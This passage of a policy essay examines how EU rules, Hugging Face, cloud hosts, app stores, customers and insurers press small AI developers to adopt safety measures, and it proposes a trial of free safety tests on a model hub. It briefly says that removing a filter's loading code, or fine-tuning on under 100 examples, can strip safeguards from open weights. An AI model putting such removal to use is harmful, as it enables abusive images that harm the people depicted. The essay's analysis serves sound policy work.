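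Under EU rules, a developer that trains a model using more than 10^23 operations must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If it releases the model under a genuinely open licence, it can skip most of the documentation. None of these duties requires it to test for harmful behaviour. The rules have applied since August 2025 and became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

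Fine-tuners have even fewer obligations. The Commission treats them as providers of a new model only if they use more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Even then, they have to document only their changes and the new training data. Suppose the letting company's two founders fine-tune a model with 4 billion parameters on 10 million tokens of tenants' questions. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, this takes 2.4 × 10^17 operations, or ten minutes on the processor above. If the original model was trained on 10 trillion tokens, the founders would need about 330,000 times as much computing to reach the threshold.

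The Commission's guidelines are not legally binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently. *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, notes that few modifications are likely to meet the threshold now, though the Commission expects more to meet it in future.

### Rules for high-risk products

The Act regulates application builders according to what their products do. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" uses such as recruitment, education and credit scoring. These rules were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts.

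The same regulation lets small firms describe their systems on a simplified form, which official assessors must accept. It also lets them scale their quality controls to their size, and it extends much of this relief to companies with up to 750 employees. But every firm must still meet the same standard of protection.

A chatbot that only answers tenants' questions is probably not high-risk under the EU AI Act. If the letting company had customers in the EU, the Act would require it to tell tenants that they were talking to a machine, but not to check the chatbot's advice on evictions.

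### The ban on fake nude images

The new ban comes closest to a safety duty for developers of every size. It forbids anyone to put an AI system on the EU market if its purpose is to make sexual images of children, or of an identifiable person without that person's consent. It also covers a system built for something else if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Users break the law only if they set out to make the images.

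The maximum fine under the AI Act is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a firm with a turnover of €200,000 would face a fine of at most €14,000.

The regulation mentions cleaned training data, filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection as possible safeguards. Free tools could supply some of these, but the developer still has to judge whether the safeguards are adequate. Under the regulation, they are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. A hobbyist can't easily tell whether last year's free filter still meets that standard.

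Published weights are harder to protect. The safeguards have to withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them "without significant technical modification", and deleting the line of code that loads a filter hardly seems significant. Safeguards trained into the model are more durable, but the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research that reversed some of them by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. A court may have to decide whether such fine-tuning is a significant modification. It may also have to decide whether a weights file with no software around it is a "system", since the Act treats models and systems separately.

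Where national law allows, the regulation lets developers test whether a system can produce child abuse images by trying to make it do so. American developers have no such protection.

Britain has used criminal law instead. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) guides police on new offences of making or supplying such generators.

### What platforms, customers and insurers demand

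Hugging Face could pressure more model makers and fine-tuners than anyone else could, because so many publish there. It scans files for malicious code but doesn't require a safety test. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, reports that a European watchdog found seven of nine top image tools on the site would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt. Only 3% of tools had any moderation, a figure that must cover many more than those nine. The report came out four months before the ban took effect, so some of the tools may have changed since.

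Cloud hosts vary in the safety measures they require. Microsoft generally requires approval before a customer can turn off its filters, but a developer who rents a bare server can run a model without any filters. App stores require little. Google Play requires apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive results inside the app. A reporting feature is cheap to build and easy to check, but it only helps after somebody has seen the content.

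Business customers could ask for test results before they buy, but many don't. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites a World Economic Forum survey in which only 37% of organisations had a process for checking the security of AI tools before using them. A small letting agency is presumably less likely to have one than the average organisation surveyed. Some customers will soon have to ask for more information, because the AI Act will require the maker of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information and technical access it needs to comply.

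Insurers could reward testing with lower premiums. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. An exclusion gives developers a reason to be careful, but a discount for testing could also give them a particular measure to adopt. In the earlier example, running free tests left the letting company $560 a year worse off, so a discount of more than that would make them worthwhile. But an insurer would offer one only if it believed that the tests predicted claims, and it has little claims history to judge by.

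| Source of pressure | Model maker | Fine-tuner | Application builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Above about 10^23 operations | Only after very heavy retraining | No |
| EU rules for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Only if it also supplies the system | Only if it also supplies the system | Yes, for listed uses |
| EU ban on fake nude images and child abuse material | Yes, if it supplies a system; unclear for weights alone | Yes, if it supplies a system; unclear for weights alone | Yes |
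| SB 53, the RAISE Act and the US framework | No small ones | No small ones | No |
| Hugging Face | File scans, no safety test | File scans, no safety test | Only if it publishes there |
| Cloud hosts | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes, through built-in filters |
| App stores | No | No | A way for users to report content |
| Business customers and insurers | Varies | Rarely, if the model is free | Varies |

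Hobbyists who fine-tune models face the least pressure to adopt safety measures. They have no customers to lose and usually no insurance, and the main European rules for models apply only to models that cost far more to develop than a hobbyist could afford.

### Exempting small firms or giving them a light duty

The best argument for exempting small firms is that compliance has a large fixed cost. ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), from a trade group for small software companies, cites official estimates that complying with the high-risk rules costs hundreds of thousands of euros for one product. It adds that the postponement doesn't reduce this cost. A bill of €200,000 is 40% of annual turnover for a firm that takes in €500,000 a year, but 0.04% for one that takes in €500 million. Costs like this could push small firms out of a market and leave their customers with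 only large firms to buy from.

The harm a model can do doesn't depend on how many people its developer employs. The adaptation that DavidAU labels "uncensored" has 1.73 million downloads, more than most companies' models get. A rule based on headcount, revenue or training compute would not cover it.

A rule based on popularity would cover it. npm, the JavaScript package registry, first required two-factor login from the maintainers of its most widely used packages, and a model hub could likewise start with its most downloaded models. At the earlier estimate of $18 a run, testing the top 10,000 would cost $180,000 each time. If the hub ran and paid for the tests, developers would only need to read the results. The main weakness is that models become popular only after release, so many people may have a dangerous one before anybody tests it. Automated downloads would also bring some harmless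 models into the tested group.

A light duty could therefore require small developers to use a safe file format, sign their files and let the hub publish the results of a standard test. Free software can do all of this. A compulsory pass mark would be much harder to justify, because the right mark depends on the product. For the same reason, the duty would do little to prevent wrong advice about evictions.

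A duty can also be so light that it achieves nothing. The AI Act used to require companies to ensure their staff understood AI well enough. The 2026 regulation requires companies only to take measures to support staff in learning about AI, and some may meet that requirement with a short video.

On balance, the evidence favours exempting small firms from expensive paperwork but not from checks that somebody else has already paid for. Cost is a strong reason to exempt them from an audit that takes months, but little reason to exempt them from a test that runs during an upload.

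### When one platform sets the rules

A requirement from Hugging Face would be quicker than legislation and would reach developers in every country. It would also let one company decide which models most people can easily find. Google has similar power over websites and can require their owners to replace a common type of certificate within about 100 days.

This power is riskier for AI because people disagree about what a model should refuse. Browser makers had little trouble agreeing that strangers shouldn't read a visitor's password. A hub that required one company's safety test would make developers everywhere follow that company's views on sex, politics and medicine. François and colleagues brought together open-source developers and researchers, who instead wanted decentralised tools that reflect different cultures and languages.

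A requirement could also favour companies that sell safety services. Gekker and colleagues disclose that several of their recommendations, including new standards and audits, could expand the market for two of the authors' own firms. RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. A hub could guard against this conflict of interest by publishing the specification for its test and accepting results from any tool that met it. ACME worked this way, so website owners could get automatic certificates from authorities other than Let's Encrypt. The hub would also need an appeals process and staff to run it.

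Developers can leave a hub they dislike, which limits the hub's power but also weakens any safety requirement it sets. Those who object most to safety measures would probably leave first, and their models might be harder to monitor elsewhere.

### Who pays for free tools

Large companies have given both money and software. ROOST started with $27 million, which over four years would be $6.75 million a year, roughly the annual budget of the organisation behind Let's Encrypt. The software includes tools that companies had already built for themselves. François reports that Roblox is publishing safety models for voice and chatbot applications, and that IBM is contributing filters and software that connects lists of risks to specific controls. Giving away these tools costs the companies little because they have already paid for the development, but the tools were built for the needs of large companies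 rather than those of small developers.

Governments have paid for testing tools such as Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. The EU has promised small firms a simplified documentation form, an automated questionnaire for assessing effects on people's rights, and priority access to "sandboxes", where regulators supervise the testing of new products. ACT welcomed some of these measures but wrote that they were still not the practical toolkit its members had wanted.

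A cheaper option is a website that helps developers find existing tools. Gekker and colleagues asked experts to rank priorities for AI security, and a shared resource hub came first for cost-effectiveness. It would list trustworthy tools, show when each was last reviewed, and include a short "Start here" section for people who build with AI but aren't security specialists. One person or a small team could start it. At $60 an hour, a full-time curator would cost about $120,000 a year.

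That ranking is weaker evidence than it sounds. It came from 14 workshop participants, plus seven other experts who judged how difficult each project would be. "Cost" in the ranking meant effort and coordination as well as money. The hub did not make the top ten for importance, so the experts apparently thought it would be easy and somewhat useful. It would also partly duplicate ROOST's public directory of safety tools, and a list helps only people who look for it.

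### When a sponsor leaves

Google's Perspective API has scored online comments for toxicity for free since 2017, but Google plans to shut it down at the end of 2026. A website that relies on it will have to find and connect another filter, then choose new score thresholds, because two filters rarely give the same comment the same score. A small site with no engineer may stop filtering comments instead.

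Open-source tools can stay in use after their sponsors stop supporting them, because anyone may copy and run the code. But somebody still has to fix bugs and keep up with new attacks. François reports that ROOST revived important projects that nobody was maintaining. ROOST also acquired Coop, its tool for reviewing flagged content, from a company called Cove and developed it further. A charity can therefore take over a tool if the owner is willing to hand over the code. Perspective runs on Google's computers, so its users would need new computers as well as the code and the model to keep it running.

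Maintaining a few tools is affordable. A team of three engineers at $120,000 each would cost $360,000 a year, and ROOST's starting fund of $27 million could support ten such teams for seven and a half years if it paid for nothing else. Computing is a bigger problem, because one $18 test of every model on Hugging Face would cost about $57 million, more than twice that fund. Charities and governments can reasonably pay for shared software, but the hubs and hosts that profit from the models would probably have to pay for the computing a universal service needs.

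Long-term funding matters more once a measure is compulsory. When an optional free test shuts down, developers lose a useful tool, but if a hub requires the test for publishing, they also can't publish there until the hub drops the rule or finds a replacement. A hub should therefore secure several years of funding and a second supplier before it requires any measure.

### A trial to settle the dispute

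Hugging Face could test the cost, pressure and judgement views directly by offering one free safety test in different ways. It would randomly assign developers who upload a new model to four groups:

1. The comparison group uploads as usual.
2. The offer group sees a button that runs the test.
3. The default group gets the test and a report automatically unless they opt out.
4. The requirement group must run the test and open the report before publishing, but may publish whatever the result.

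The hub should assign developers rather than individual models to groups, because a developer who encountered the test on one upload might use it on the next. Researchers would separately test every submitted model at the start and retest the seriously faulty ones after 90 days, using different questions that the developers never saw. The main outcome would be the share of seriously faulty models that their developers had repaired, since take-up would show only that the test had run.

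| Result | View it supports |
|---|---|
| The default leads to many more repairs, and the requirement adds little | Cost view |
| The offer and the default change little, but the requirement leads to many more repairs | Pressure view |
| Many developers take the test, but few more of them repair their models | Judgement view |

Suppose 10% of developers with a faulty model would repair it without prompting. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15%, the trial would need about 910 such developers in each group, by the standard formula and after allowing for three comparisons between groups. If one new model in five had a serious fault, the hub would have to enrol about 18,200 developers. At $18 a run, the researchers' tests would cost about $390,000, including the second round for the faulty models.

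The researchers would also have to count developers who gave up on an upload, and look for their models on other sites. Otherwise a requirement could seem to make models safer when it had only driven the worst ones elsewhere. They should also ask developers how much of their own testing they did, since less testing in the groups that received reports would suggest false assurance. If a model turned out to be extremely dangerous, the hub would have to act regardless of which group its developer was in.

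A trial on one hub would probably understate the effect of a law, because developers can't avoid a law by switching sites. It would also miss most application builders, because they don't upload models. A cloud host could run a similar trial of a content filter with those builders, and compare how many harmful answers reached users and how many reasonable questions went unanswered. Both trials should last at least a year, because some developers, like some pension savers, would eventually have adopted safety measures without a default.
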